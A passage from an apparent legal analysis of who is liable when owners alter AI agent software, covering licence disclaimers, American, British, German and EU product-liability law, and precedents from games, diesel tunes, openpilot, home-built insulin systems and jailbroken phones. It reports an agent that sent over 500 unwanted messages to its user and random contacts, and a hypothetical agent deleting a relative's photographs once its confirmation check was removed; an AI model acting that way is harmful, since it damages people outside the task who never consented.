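Section 8 also expressly mentions negligence, while the MIT licence refers only to "tort". In *Gross v. Sweet* (1979), the New York Court of Appeals let a student parachutist sue for negligence although he had signed away "any and all claims", because the release did not make unmistakably clear that it covered the school's own carelessness. Mitchell warns that courts read such clauses narrowly and against the party they protect. "Tort" is more specific than "any and all claims", but a consumer's lawyer would still argue that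 it is not clear enough to exclude negligence.

### A refund of zero

In March 2026 an OpenClaw user asked Steinberger to refund the cost of tokens, the units of text that model companies charge for. According to Claw Times, which drew on a Business Insider report, the user had spent more than eight hours setting up the agent to work on confidential board documents, then more hours correcting wrong figures, invented data and contradictions. The user had paid nothing for OpenClaw itself. Steinberger posted the request on X and offered to refund that amount, writing "Rounded up to zero." When a commenter objected that many jurisdictions provide remedies for damages, Steinberger pointed to the licence.

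He had a good answer about the refund itself. *Agents Unleashed*, an article on the software, explains that OpenClaw is free, but the companies that host the models may charge for tokens. The user had presumably paid one of those companies under a separate contract. Compensation for the wasted hours would be damages, which the MIT clause also excludes.

This user was in a poor position to challenge the clause because they had chosen the software, used it for business and lost only time and money. The disclaimer is at its strongest in a case like this. The dispute never reached a court, so Steinberger's reply is only one side's view of the law.

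### People who never accepted the licence

Maria's brother did not download the program or agree to anything. The Apache disclaimer does not apply to him, because it excludes liability only to "You", the licensee. The MIT clause names no one and reads as if it applied to everyone, but a private document cannot cancel the rights of someone who isn't a party to it. Mitchell describes these clauses as protection against lawsuits by licensees.

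Because agents send messages and handle other people's files, they are likely to affect strangers as well as their users. The software engineer Chris Boyd told Bloomberg Law that after he gave OpenClaw access to iMessage in early 2026, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts (*AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages*, 2026). Boyd had at most accepted the licence for himself, and neither his wife nor the contacts had any dealings with the maintainers.

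Being outside the licence removes one obstacle for Maria's brother and the neighbour, but each still has to make out a claim in tort.

The licence may nevertheless affect who ends up paying the brother. In the earlier example, a $10,000 loss is split 60 to 40 between Maria and the maintainer, and each is liable for the whole. If Maria pays the full sum, she would ordinarily try to recover $4,000 from the maintainer. The maintainer could answer that she accepted a licence that rules out "any claim". Apache's narrower phrase, "liable to You for damages", makes it easier for her to argue that she is only asking the maintainer to pay its share of the brother's damages. If the maintainer pays first, neither licence prevents it from seeking $6,000 from her.

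### Whether the disclaimer binds Maria

Even a user may not have accepted the terms. Gomulkiewicz wrote that users of open-source software typically agree by clicking a button or by using, modifying or distributing the program. American courts have been stricter about terms that people never saw. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), the Second Circuit refused to enforce an arbitration clause against people who had downloaded a free program, because they could download it without scrolling down to the notice about the terms. Maria may have asked a coding model to install the agent and never opened the folder that contains the licence.

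The maintainers would reply that Maria cannot take the permission and reject the conditions attached to it. Lawyers have long argued about whether a public licence is a contract or only a permission with conditions. González de Alaiza Cardona argues that licences requiring people to share their changed versions on the same terms are contracts, so the ordinary rules on agreement and disclaimers apply to them. If the MIT licence is only a permission, its refusal of liability is more like a warning sign. A court might consider it when deciding what risks Maria took, but not treat it as enough to defeat her claim.

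Nearly every American state has adopted a version of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute whose Article 2 governs sales of goods and sets its own conditions for disclaimers. Under section 2-316, as given in the New York State Senate's *Exclusion or Modification of Warranties*, a written exclusion of the implied warranty of merchantability must use the word "merchantability" and be conspicuous. An exclusion of fitness for a purpose must be in writing and conspicuous. A phrase such as "as is" can also exclude implied warranties, unless the circumstances indicate otherwise. The MIT text contains the required words, in capitals. Capitals hardly help if nobody opens the file, and Mitchell doubts that they make a clause conspicuous on their own.

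Under Section 2-316, a general disclaimer does not cancel a seller's specific promise when the two cannot reasonably be reconciled. If a company sold Maria an agent and advertised that it "always asks before deleting", the words "as is" would not cancel that promise. Her own change would weaken her claim more than the disclaimer would, because the agent did ask before she changed it.

Section 2-719, set out in the New York State Senate's *Contractual Modification or Limitation of Remedy*, lets a seller exclude consequential damages, meaning losses that follow from a defect, unless the exclusion is unconscionable, or grossly unfair. The law presumes that an exclusion is unconscionable when it covers personal injury from consumer goods. New Jersey's highest court applied that presumption in *Collins v. Uniroyal* (1974), where a tyre maker had guaranteed its tyre against blowouts but limited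 the remedy to a new tyre, even if a blowout killed someone. The plaintiff won on the broken guarantee but lost on strict liability. The presumption does not cover lost photographs, a plumber's fee, or commercial losses like those of the user with the board documents. It would matter only if someone were physically harmed, for example if Maria's agent switched off her heating and she fell ill.

These rules probably do not cover a free download. The online textbook chapter *Uniform Commercial Code & Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act* says that courts have generally treated software as goods, but that the Code generally does not apply to licences, because they do not transfer ownership. Many courts have made an exception for commercial licences that work like sales. Maria's download from volunteers had no price, which the Code's definition of a sale requires. The implied warranty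 of merchantability also comes only from a merchant, someone who deals in goods of that kind. The volunteers may therefore be disclaiming warranties they never gave. The company in the hosted variant is more exposed to warranty claims because it charges a fee, though a court might class its product as a service. The AI LEAD Act, a bill before the US Senate, would restrict some contract terms that limit liability for AI.

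### Conduct that no disclaimer excuses

Many American courts will not let a party contract out of liability for intentional harm or gross negligence, which is carelessness extreme enough to amount to indifference to others' safety. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), a dispatcher at a fire-alarm company misunderstood a call from a building and disregarded its fire signals. The New York Court of Appeals held that the contract protected the company from liability for ordinary negligence but could not do so for gross negligence, and left it to a trial to decide whether the company had been grossly negligent.

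A user would have a very weak case against a maintainer over an ordinary bug, and probably also over a decision to let owners switch off confirmations, which many careful people regard as a reasonable feature. The case would be stronger if the maintainers had known that an update silently disabled the deletion check and had released it anyway.

British consumer law depends more on whether the supplier is in business and whether the consumer paid. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, digital content that a trader sells must be of satisfactory quality and fit for its purpose, and the trader cannot exclude those rights. Those rights do not ordinarily cover a program that is free to everyone. Even then, a trader cannot use a contract or notice to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence, and its other exclusions must be fair. A trader is someone acting for purposes related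 to their trade, business, craft or profession. These rules therefore do not apply to a hobbyist, but they probably apply to a company that gives away agent software to attract customers.

German law can protect the author of free software even without a licence disclaimer. Under section 521 of the Civil Code, a person who makes a gift is liable only for intent and gross negligence, and German lawyers often treat free software as a gift. In 1984 the Federal Court of Justice applied this standard to potato pulp that a food company had given a farmer as cattle feed, and extended it to related tort claims. Blanket exclusions of liability in standard terms are often unenforceable in Germany, so the MIT clause could well be void there. The author, as a giver, would still be liable only for intent and gross negligence, which is close to the limit the Apache licence sets in brackets. Maria's brother,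 who received no gift, could argue that section 521 does not limit his claim.

### What the courts have enforced so far

The best-known American decision on open-source licences, *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), concerned model-train software published by a volunteer project that Robert Jacobsen led. A competitor copied some of the project's files into a commercial product without naming the authors or marking its changes, both of which the licence required. The Federal Circuit, a US appeals court, held that these requirements were conditions of the permission to copy, so ignoring them could infringe copyright. The decision shows that a licence can have legal force even though nobody pays for it, and people sometimes cite it as proof that open-source licences hold up in court. But the court was protecting an author whose work had been copied, not deciding a claim by someone harmed by using the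 software, and it did not rule on whether a disclaimer defeats a tort claim.

*Jacobsen* has some bearing on the sharing variant, in which Maria publishes her changed agent. The Apache licence requires anyone who distributes modified files to mark them prominently as changed. From that notice, a stranger who installs her version would learn that it differs from the original, but not that the confirmation check is gone. The MIT licence requires only that she keep the original notice. If she ignored Apache's requirement, the copyright holders could sue her for infringement, as Jacobsen did. The stranger could not, but he could point to the missing notice as a sign of carelessness.

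It is also unclear whether the disclaimer protects Maria when she shares the program. The MIT clause covers "the authors or copyright holders", but she only typed one sentence, which a coding model turned into an edit. American copyright law requires a human author, so she may hold no copyright in the change. She would then have to argue that "authors" includes a person who asked for the edit, and courts do not read such clauses broadly in favour of the people they protect.

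No well-known judgment holds an open-source author liable in tort for harm the software did to a user. This is only limited evidence that authors are not liable, because settlements and small claims leave little public trace and an unpaid programmer is rarely worth suing. The closest case is the English *Tulip Trading v. van der Laan* (2023), in which a company said that it had lost access to a fortune in bitcoin and that the software's developers owed it a duty to help. The Court of Appeal thought the duty arguable enough for a trial, but the claim collapsed before trial.

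### When a free project stops being a hobby

Besides the risk of driving contributors away, two good reasons to limit volunteers' liability are that they do not control what people do with their code and that they receive almost none of the benefit. An author who had to pay for every accident would be wise to publish nothing. Legislators have accepted similar reasoning elsewhere. The US Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 shields unpaid volunteers for nonprofit organisations, but not the organisations themselves, from liability for ordinary negligence. EU product liability law exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

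OpenClaw fits this description less well than it did when Steinberger built the first version in an hour. OpenAI hired him in February 2026, as Mijares Torres (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, and he planned to transfer the project to an independent foundation, according to Willison (2026). PC Gamer's *The creator of OpenClaw used $1,300,000+ of OpenAI tokens in 30 days* described a team of three people running about 100 coding agents. By October his usage had reached $10 million a month, at OpenAI's expense, according to Cawley (2026) in *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens*. Those sums may include work on other projects, but a developer with that much support can afford to test what happens when an owner tells the agent to stop asking for permission. He also seems less likely to give up programming for fear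 of a lawsuit.

The benefits no longer all go to strangers, either. A company that sells access to models gains when people run agents, because every agent uses tokens. But OpenClaw works with models from many companies, so OpenAI does not get all of that gain. Paying a maintainer also does not by itself make a sponsor responsible for the maintainer's decisions. Maria's brother would need evidence that the sponsor influenced the software's design or release.

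Not everyone involved in a sponsored project is well paid. More than 18,000 people reported problems or proposed changes to OpenClaw within eight months, according to The AI Corner, a newsletter. The MIT licence offers the same protection to a student who corrected one line as to the people who choose the default settings, but negligence law can treat them differently because their roles differ. Unlike the student, the people who approve each release can know how the whole program handles deletions, and they decide whether the next version will require confirmation before it deletes a folder.

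## Modified games, cars, phones and insulin pumps: what the precedents decided, 1998 to 2026

People were altering the software in things they owned long before coding models could do it for them. They built new levels for games, disabled the pollution controls on diesel trucks, added self-steering software to ordinary cars, and connected insulin pumps to home-made dosing programs. Copyright judges, consumer-protection officials and safety regulators decided most of the resulting disputes. Few of the disputes ended in a ruling on who must compensate an injured person, so they are only indirect guides to Maria's case.

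### Games: player-made levels and a hidden scene

The shooting game Duke Nukem 3D came with 29 levels and a Build Editor, a program that let players make more without rewriting the game. Its publisher, FormGen, encouraged players to post their levels online. Micro Star, a distributor, downloaded 300 of them and sold them on a CD. In *Micro Star v. FormGen Inc* (Kozinski, 1998), a federal appeals court found that Micro Star had probably infringed FormGen's copyright and ordered a halt to sales while the case continued.

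The levels contained none of FormGen's pictures. Each was a file of instructions for which picture the game should put where, so Micro Star argued that it had copied nothing. The court compared the files to sheet music, which describes a melody in full but contains no sound, and treated the levels as unauthorised sequels. Micro Star also argued that FormGen had given up its rights by supplying the editor and urging people to use it. The court accepted that FormGen might have given up its exclusive right to make levels and distribute them free. But FormGen had kept the right to profit from them, and its licence required players to offer new levels "solely for free."

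A maker can therefore invite people to change its product and still enforce limits on the changes, which would help an agent maintainer that had invited only harmless ones. However, FormGen had put its limit in writing, and the MIT licence contains no similar limit. The dispute was about who could make money from the levels, not about an injury, so the court had no reason to consider whether FormGen would be responsible for a level that harmed someone.

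The makers of Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas faced heavier consequences for a change that players made. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, describes the case in its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2006). Rockstar Games and its parent company, Take-Two, had left an interactive sex scene in the game's code but blocked access to it in normal play. On June 9, 2005, two days after the PC version came out, enthusiasts posted a program called Hot Coffee that switched the scene on. PC players only had to download and install it. Console players needed modified or extra hardware, special software and cheat codes.

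Rockstar at first blamed hackers. In July the Entertainment Software Rating Board, the industry body that sets age ratings, revoked the game's Mature rating, and the companies agreed not to contest a change to Adults Only. They also had to relabel or recall their stock and supply a patch that disabled the scene. Most shops refused to sell the relabelled game.

The board's published rules at the time did not require companies to disclose content that players could reach only by modifying the code. The FTC still alleged deception, because the companies had advertised a rating without telling buyers that the disc held unrated material that might change it. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, and GameSpot's *FTC ends 'Hot Coffee' probe* reported that they paid no fine. Breaking the settlement could cost them up to $11,000 per violation,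 according to The Washington Times (2006), which also reported lawmakers' complaints that the agency had waited nearly a year and then done very little.

In Hot Coffee, the companies had to answer for an alteration they had not made because the material it exposed was their own. That is narrower than the rule sometimes drawn from the case, that a publisher answers for its modders. If the modders had drawn the scene themselves, the companies would have had a much stronger defense. Maria's agent resembles the game in one respect, since the ability to erase a folder was in the maintainer's code all along and the confirmation check only held it back. A hosting company that advertised an agent that "always asks first" could face a similar complaint if it knew that one chat message would stop the agent from asking and did not tell customers. Volunteers who advertise nothing have less to fear from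 deception law. Maria's brother would gain little either way, because the FTC's settlement set rules for the companies' future conduct and compensated nobody.

### Engines: a law that reaches the toolmaker

Under the US Clean Air Act, a truck's owner, the mechanic who alters it and the company that sells the tool can all be liable for the same alteration. Section 203(a)(3) forbids anyone to knowingly remove or disable a vehicle's emission controls after the vehicle is sold. A separate clause forbids anyone to make, sell or install a part, including software, if one of its principal effects is to bypass or defeat those controls and the person knows, or should know, that buyers will use it that way. Lawyers call such a part a defeat device. The clause applies to companies that sell defeat devices to vehicle owners as well as to manufacturers like Volkswagen, which built one into its own diesel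 cars.

By the 2010s, a truck owner without the expertise to rewrite an engine's control software could install someone else's version by plugging a device called a tuner into the diagnostic port. Software known as a "delete tune" let the engine run with its emission controls disabled or removed. In 2020 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that owners had removed the controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks in about a decade. The agency concentrated on the sellers, who were fewer and easier to find. In 2015 the seller H&S Performance agreed to pay $1 million after selling more than 100,000 tuners.

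EZ Lynk is a harder case. It sells a device and an app that let drivers install tunes written by other people. The government sued in 2021, and EZ Lynk replied that it was only a platform. In 2024 a trial judge dismissed the case under section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for what their users post. The Second Circuit reversed the dismissal in August 2025 because the government had alleged that the company worked with the people who wrote delete tunes, rather than just distributing the tunes. The ruling let the case continue without deciding whether the product was illegal. In January 2026 the Justice Department announced that it would stop bringing criminal charges for tampering with vehicles' onboard diagnostics, though civil penalties remain available.

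EZ Lynk's position is close to that of a company that runs a directory of agent skills. Congress has not protected an agent's confirmation checks the way the Clean Air Act protects a vehicle's emissions controls. If it did, a skill sold as a way to remove confirmation prompts might well count as a defeat device. A general coding model probably would not, because removing safety checks is a tiny part of what it does. The Clean Air Act also makes the alteration itself an offence, so the government doesn't have to show that the exhaust made anyone ill, whereas Maria's brother has to prove a loss and trace it to a particular defendant.

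### openpilot: open code with a protected core

Comma.ai, a start-up founded by the hacker George Hotz, planned in 2016 to sell a $999 kit called the comma one that would let certain Honda and Acura cars steer themselves and control their speed. On October 27 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, sent the company a letter with 15 questions, which Tatarevic (2016) reviewed in *These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel*. The agency asked on which roads, at what speeds and in what weather the device was safe, how the company had tested this, and what would happen if someone plugged it into an unsupported car. It "strongly" encouraged the company to delay sales until it could ensure the product was safe, and threatened a fine of $21,000 a day if no answers arrived by November 10. The agency could also prohibit sales if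 it found the device defective, according to Fortune (2016).

Tatarevic thought the company could have answered in a day. Hotz cancelled the product instead, and on November 30 the company published its driving software, openpilot, with plans for building the hardware. Korosec (2016), in *This Famous iPhone Hacker Is Releasing His Self-Driving Software Into the Wild*, wrote that it did so to get around regulators and to improve the software faster with outside help. Nextgov's *To Dodge Regulators, Self-Driving Car Startup Released All Its Code for Free* (2016) emphasized the first reason more. The company also stood to gain data. Hotz said 100 home-built devices would give it the second-largest network of self-driving cars, after Tesla's.

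NHTSA made no ruling in 2016, so the episode shows only that a letter can stop a product and that its maker can then publish the design. In *Who's Liable for George Hotz's Self-Driving Software?*, IEEE Spectrum asked several lawyers whether the maker escapes liability by publishing. Most thought the risk passed to whoever used the code. Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, compared code to instructions, which people may generally publish under the First Amendment even when following them is dangerous. But Michael Overly, a licensing lawyer, said an injured third party is not bound by the MIT licence and could sue for negligence.

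Walsh's argument was strongest in 2016, when people had to assemble hardware before the published code could do anything. It is weaker for agent software, which starts acting on a computer soon after someone installs it.

Comma.ai went back to selling devices, and owners can now install an altered version of openpilot, called a fork, by typing in a web address. The company tries to keep these forks safe by separating the parts people may freely change from the parts they should leave alone. Commands from the neural network that interprets the camera images reach the car only through the panda, a circuit board with its own small program that connects the device to the car's internal network. The panda lets commands through only after the driver has switched on cruise control, blocks them when she brakes, and limits how sharply the system can steer. At that limit, the system takes about 0.9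 seconds to move the car one metre sideways, which is meant to give the driver time to react.

Because these limits do not depend on the neural network, *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, a post on the company's blog, invites users to "mess with" the models, the screens and the tuning. It asks them not to change the panda's code or the driver monitoring, which uses a camera to check that the driver is paying attention.

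The company's current rules are stricter. The *Safety* page of its documentation prohibits forks from disabling or weakening driver monitoring or the checks on excessive steering and acceleration. A fork that alters the safety code loses the right to use the openpilot trademark and must still pass the full set of safety tests, including new tests for its changes. Comma.ai bans forks that break the rules, and their users, from its servers.

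The MIT licence lets anyone alter the code, so comma.ai relies on its name and online services, which the licence does not give away. Some developers care about these. sunnypilot's *Prohibited Safety Modifications* commits that fork to the company's policy and lists changes it will not accept, such as letting the car resume accelerating by itself when the driver releases the brake. Others accept the ban, which does not stop a device from steering the car. The notice on Apilot, a fork with Korean documentation, states that comma.ai has listed it as unsafe, probably because of changes to driver monitoring, and that users are responsible for any accident.

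Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reported that the federal regulator opened an investigation into about 30,000 comma devices and openpilot itself on September 21, 2026. Five cars had hit stopped or slow-moving vehicles in their own lane, killing three people and injuring 11 others. NHTSA has confirmed that the system was on or engaged in several of the crashes. It also quotes the company's advertising, including the phrase "hands free driving for the car you already have," though the fine print requires an alert driver.

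Some of the cars may have been running forks. According to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, a Toyota in Louisiana was using a fork called FrogPilot when it struck an empty police car parked with its lights flashing, killing two back-seat passengers. 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), from a Chinese car-industry magazine, cautions that a device can be on without being in control, and that on some models the car's original system still handles the braking. Investigators therefore have to establish which software was running and which system controlled the speed before they can assign fault.

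The crashes also point to a gap in the safety code, because the cars allegedly did too little about an obstacle ahead. The panda prevents violent actions, such as jerking the wheel, and according to the blog post, "doing nothing is always a safe option" in a system of this type. A fork could leave the panda untouched, pass every test and still drive into a parked car. The investigation could end in a recall, but it cannot award damages to the families and may never settle how a court would divide those damages between comma.ai, a fork's author and the driver.

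### Insulin: from home-built systems to a cleared product

People with type 1 diabetes have to judge their insulin doses day and night, and too much or too little can be fatal. In the mid-2010s, patients and their relatives published free programs, including OpenAPS and Loop, that read a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjust an insulin pump. Many users relied on old Medtronic pumps with a security flaw that let outside devices send commands to the pump. Users had to assemble the system themselves, and Loop users also had to turn its source code into a working app on their own computers. Volunteers wrote step-by-step guides for people who had never programmed.

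In May 2019 the FDA, the American medicines and devices regulator, warned patients against using unauthorised diabetes systems after a patient using one received an insulin overdose and needed medical care. The patient had an authorised sensor, but an unauthorised device converted its signal into glucose readings, which a dosing program then used (Healthcare Purchasing News, *FDA Safety Communication*, 2019). The FDA could not tell whether the readings were wrong or the program had misread them (Medtech Insight, *QUOTED. 22 May 2019. US FDA*, 2019). It had approved most of the usual components of such systems individually but had never cleared them for use together (Los Angeles Times, *A diabetes patient hurt by a do-it-yourself pancreas prompts an FDA warning*, 2019).

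Maria's brother could have the same difficulty with proof if several suppliers' models and skills were involved and nobody recorded what each one did.

The FDA did not punish the patient. MedTech Dive reported that the agency knew of manufacturers marketing devices illegally, and the FDA's rules mainly target such suppliers. Much of the tinkering had been possible because of a weakness in Medtronic's old pumps. The company recalled the vulnerable models in June 2019 because strangers could exploit the same weakness, but some patients kept theirs.

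The home-built systems performed much better in later studies than a single overdose might suggest. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop Open Source Automated Insulin Delivery System* (Lum et al., 2021) followed 558 new users for six months. Their time in the target glucose range rose from 67 to 73 percent. Severe episodes of low blood sugar fell to about 19 per 100 person-years, from 181 in the three months before the study, based on users' recall. The study had no comparison group, and people willing to build their own system are probably unusually careful patients.

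Burnside and colleagues (2022) avoided that problem in a randomised trial, *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*. They assigned 97 children and adults either to an open-source system or to a pump and sensor without automatic dosing. After 24 weeks, time in the target range had risen from 61.2 to 71.2 percent with the open-source system and fallen from 57.7 to 54.5 percent without it. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, or more than three hours a day. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar. But the researchers gave everyone in the open-source group the same set-up, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when a user rewrites the dosing rules to suit herself.

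In January 2023 the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop for people aged six and over. The nonprofit Tidepool had prepared this version of Loop for approval, and it reached American patients in 2025 as part of the twiist insulin pump, which Sequel Med Tech sells. Responsibility differs sharply between the cleared and home-built versions, although their software is closely related. The companies behind the cleared version must investigate complaints, report serious injuries and recall faulty products, and patients can sue them, since this kind of clearance does not generally block claims under state law. People who build Loop at home get a notice that they do so at their own risk. The American Diabetes Association tells clinicians in its guidelines that they cannot prescribe home-built systems but should help patients who use them stay safe. No well-known judgment decides who pays when a home-built system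 injures its builder.

This is the most encouraging of the precedents, but it is easy to draw too much from it. Amateurs produced software good enough for a regulator to clear, but it took years, with thousands of users comparing results. The person who took the risk was usually the person who would be hurt, or that person's parent, whereas Maria took a risk with her brother's photographs and her neighbour's money.

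### Phones: permission to jailbreak, but no right to repairs

Jailbreaking an iPhone removes Apple's restrictions so that the owner can install software from outside its store. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 generally forbids breaking such digital locks, but the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. Smartphone owners have had one for jailbreaking since 2010, and the latest round, in 2024, renewed it until 2027. The exemption covers owners who break the lock, but the Librarian has no power to exempt the sale of tools for doing so. Under the Clean Air Act, by contrast, both owners and toolmakers can be liable.

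Apple opposed the first exemption, arguing among other things that altered phones could disrupt mobile networks. It lost on copyright, but it did not have to support the phones. Under its published policy, it may refuse service for a device with unauthorised software. The federal Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act stops companies from making a warranty depend on the use of their own branded parts or repair services, but how it applies to unauthorised software is less clear. In practice, many owners who jailbreak a phone bear the cost if it stops working.

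Some people who jailbroke their iPhones did not know what else they had changed. In November 2009 a worm spread among jailbroken iPhones whose owners had installed a remote-login program and never changed the default password. The first version only replaced the wallpaper with a picture of the singer Rick Astley, but a later one tried to steal the banking details of Dutch customers. The owners had followed instructions from the internet to get more apps, and had also opened their phones to strangers. That is close to what happened to Maria, who wanted fewer interruptions.

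### What carries over to agents

| Precedent | Who made the change, and how hard it was | What the maker did | Who bore the consequence | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke Nukem levels (1998) | Players, with an editor supplied with the game | Encouraged free levels and sued over paid ones | The distributor, which had to stop selling them | Copyright |
| Hot Coffee (2005–06) | Enthusiasts wrote the program; PC players had only to install it | Blamed hackers, then issued a patch and a clean version | The publisher, through a lost rating and a recall | Industry ratings and consumer-protection law |
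| Delete tunes | Experts wrote them; truck owners and mechanics loaded them | Vehicle makers had fitted the controls that the tunes defeat | Mostly the sellers of the tools | Clean Air Act |
| openpilot forks | Outside developers; owners install a fork from a web address | Published the code, protected a core and banned unsafe forks | Undecided; the 2026 investigation is open | Road-safety regulation |
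| Home-built insulin systems | Patients, with detailed guides | Medtronic recalled its vulnerable pumps; Tidepool obtained clearance for a version of Loop | The patients, unless they use the cleared product | Medical-device regulation |
| Jailbroken phones | Experts found the flaws; owners ran their tools | Fixed the flaws and reserved the right to refuse service | The owners | A copyright exemption and warranty terms |

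None of these outcomes establishes whether someone in the brother's position is owed compensation. The closest rule is still the substantial modification defence from the factory cases. The precedents are more useful as a record of the conditions under which people used to alter software, several of which no longer apply when users can change an agent by talking to it.

Many dangerous changes stayed rare because they took skill to write, even when they were easy to install. In 2010 an iPhone owner could jailbreak the phone by visiting a website, but only because a gifted programmer had found the flaws the site exploited. Makers have relied on this need for skill. According to the documentation of opendbc, the code library that contains openpilot's safety rules, the official releases disable some of the panda's less restricted modes, and anyone who wants them has to compile the program and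 load it onto the board. That was a reasonable barrier when it took an evening of study, but a coding model can do the compiling, and the owner may not learn that the barrier existed.

People who wrote earlier modifications also usually knew what the changes did. Someone who wrote a delete tune meant to defeat the emission controls, and Apilot's notice lists the safety-related parts it has altered. People who only installed modifications knew less, as the iPhone worm showed, but they could ask the author or read what other users had found. Nobody in Maria's household wrote the edit to her agent, and her only account of it is one line from the model that made it. This is a problem for her brother, because the only person he can easily sue may be the one who knew least about the change.

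Finally, earlier modifications had many users. Thousands of patients ran nearly the same version of Loop, so a fault that affected one was likely to affect others, and someone would report it. Regulators could test a tuner or list a fork by name. Maria's altered agent exists in only one copy, so no other owner has found its faults or discussed them on a forum, and the maintainer cannot warn people about a version it has never seen. If she puts it online, as in the sharing variant, it begins to spread like an ordinary fork, but no developer can tell the stranger what is missing.

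## European law from 2024 to December 2026

The disputes over games, cars and insulin pumps did not settle who compensates an injured stranger. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) comes closer to an answer. It replaces a 1985 directive and makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm that their defective products cause to individuals. It also covers software and sets out when a person who alters a product takes over its maker's liability.

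A directive sets out what member states' laws must achieve, and each state writes its own statute to achieve it. The deadline for this directive is 9 December 2026. Its articles are binding. The recitals, numbered paragraphs in the preamble, help judges interpret the articles but cannot override them. This distinction matters for agents because some of the most relevant sentences are in the recitals.

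The new rules apply to products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which left products first sold on that day under neither the old law nor the new one. A correction has since fixed this, as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes. If Maria installed a version released in November, the old law governs it. A later update could bring it under the new law, since recitals 39 and 40 treat a product as new once an update has substantially modified it.

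### Software and the losses that count

Article 4 of the 2024 Product Liability Directive lists software among products. According to recital 13, software is a product whether it runs on the user's computer or on a company's servers, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Agent software, hosted agents and coding models can therefore all be products.

The same recital excludes information, such as e-books and "the mere source code of software". This leaves some doubt about whether a NanoClaw skill is a product. A skill is largely written instructions, so its author could argue that he published a manual. An injured person would compare it to a file that directs a 3D printer, which the directive treats as a product. The comparison is good, but the directive expressly lists printer files and does not mention text that steers a model.

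Article 6 covers death, personal injury, damage to property and, for the first time, the destruction or corruption of data. Recital 20 gives the example of files deleted from a hard drive. Maria's brother therefore does not have to argue that photographs are property, but he does have to show that he never used them for work. The directive excludes data with any professional use, so he loses this claim if he sells prints from the archive now and then. However, it excludes physical things only if their owner uses them exclusively for work, so a camera that he takes both to weddings and on holiday would be covered.

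Even if he wins, he may receive little. The directive covers the cost of recovering the files, but if a free backup exists, there may be no material loss. If nobody can recover them, most of his loss is sentimental, and the directive leaves compensation for that to national law. German law generally grants it for injuries to people, not for lost belongings. He can now claim even a small recovery bill, because the old law's €500 deduction for property damage no longer applies (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

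The neighbour has no claim under the directive, because purely economic loss does not trigger liability by itself (recital 24). *Agents IA* (2026), from the French trade publication ActuIA, makes the same distinction for companies that sell agents under their own brand, stating that they are liable without fault for harm to people but not for money the agent loses.

### When free software stops being exempt

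Article 2(2) exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Under recital 14, contributing code or posting it in an open repository does not put a product on the market unless done in the course of business. Software from non-profit organisations is normally exempt too.

A project loses the exemption if it charges a price, or if it requires personal data and uses it for anything other than improving security, compatibility or interoperability. It can collect crash reports to fix a security hole and stay exempt, but not keep owners' conversations to train a model. Many projects fall between these two cases. Maintainers may use usage statistics to decide which features to build, which is not one of the permitted uses, and an agent that reads messages and calendars can hardly report on its work without revealing something personal.

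A company does not qualify for the exemption just by giving its software away, because the directive's definition of supply in the course of business includes free supply. Januschewsky, who builds software with Claude Code, says with some hesitation that he would not count on the exemption for a free tool offered on a company's website. NanoCo, which maintains NanoClaw, is probably in that position. It is less clear whether the exemption covers OpenClaw, because OpenAI supports its founder and the directive has no rule on sponsors.

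Under recital 15, a company that builds volunteers' code into a commercial product is liable for defects in that code, and the volunteers are not. A commercial supplier cannot use an "as is" clause to avoid liability to an injured person, because Article 15 prohibits limiting that liability by contract or national law.

### Control after release

American courts in the *Robinson* line judge a machine by its condition when it left the factory. Article 11 of the directive starts from a similar idea, as a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when the product came onto the market. But the manufacturer loses that defence if the defect comes from software, a connected digital service, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, and that cause was within its control.

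According to Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control in any of these situations:

- It changes the product or adds a component itself.
- It authorises or consents to somebody else doing so.
- It is able to supply updates, directly or through someone else.

The directive's list has neither "and" nor "or" before the item on updates. The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), inserts "oder" ("or"), so any one item is enough.

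On a broad reading, almost every maintained program remains within its maker's control, including lines that an owner's coding model has rewritten. On a narrower reading, control depends on where the particular software that caused the defect came from. Article 11 supports the narrower reading because it requires the cause itself to be within the maker's control. Recital 50 also supports it, describing software as within the maker's control when the maker supplies it or agrees to its supply. Under this reading, NanoCo is not answerable for everything Maria's coding model writes just because it can send her an update.

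The German government's bill is more favourable to victims than the directive. It removes the defence whenever the manufacturer has kept control in one of the listed ways and the defect comes from software or a substantial modification. It omits the directive's requirement that the modification itself be within the manufacturer's control. A claimant's lawyer would certainly start with that omission, but German judges have to interpret the statute in line with the directive, so the argument may fail on the first appeal.

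### The modifier who is not a manufacturer

Under Article 8(2), a person who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then makes it available on the market or puts it into service, counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. Whether a modification is substantial depends first on product safety law. If that law sets no threshold, Article 4(18) supplies a test with two parts, and the modification must meet both:

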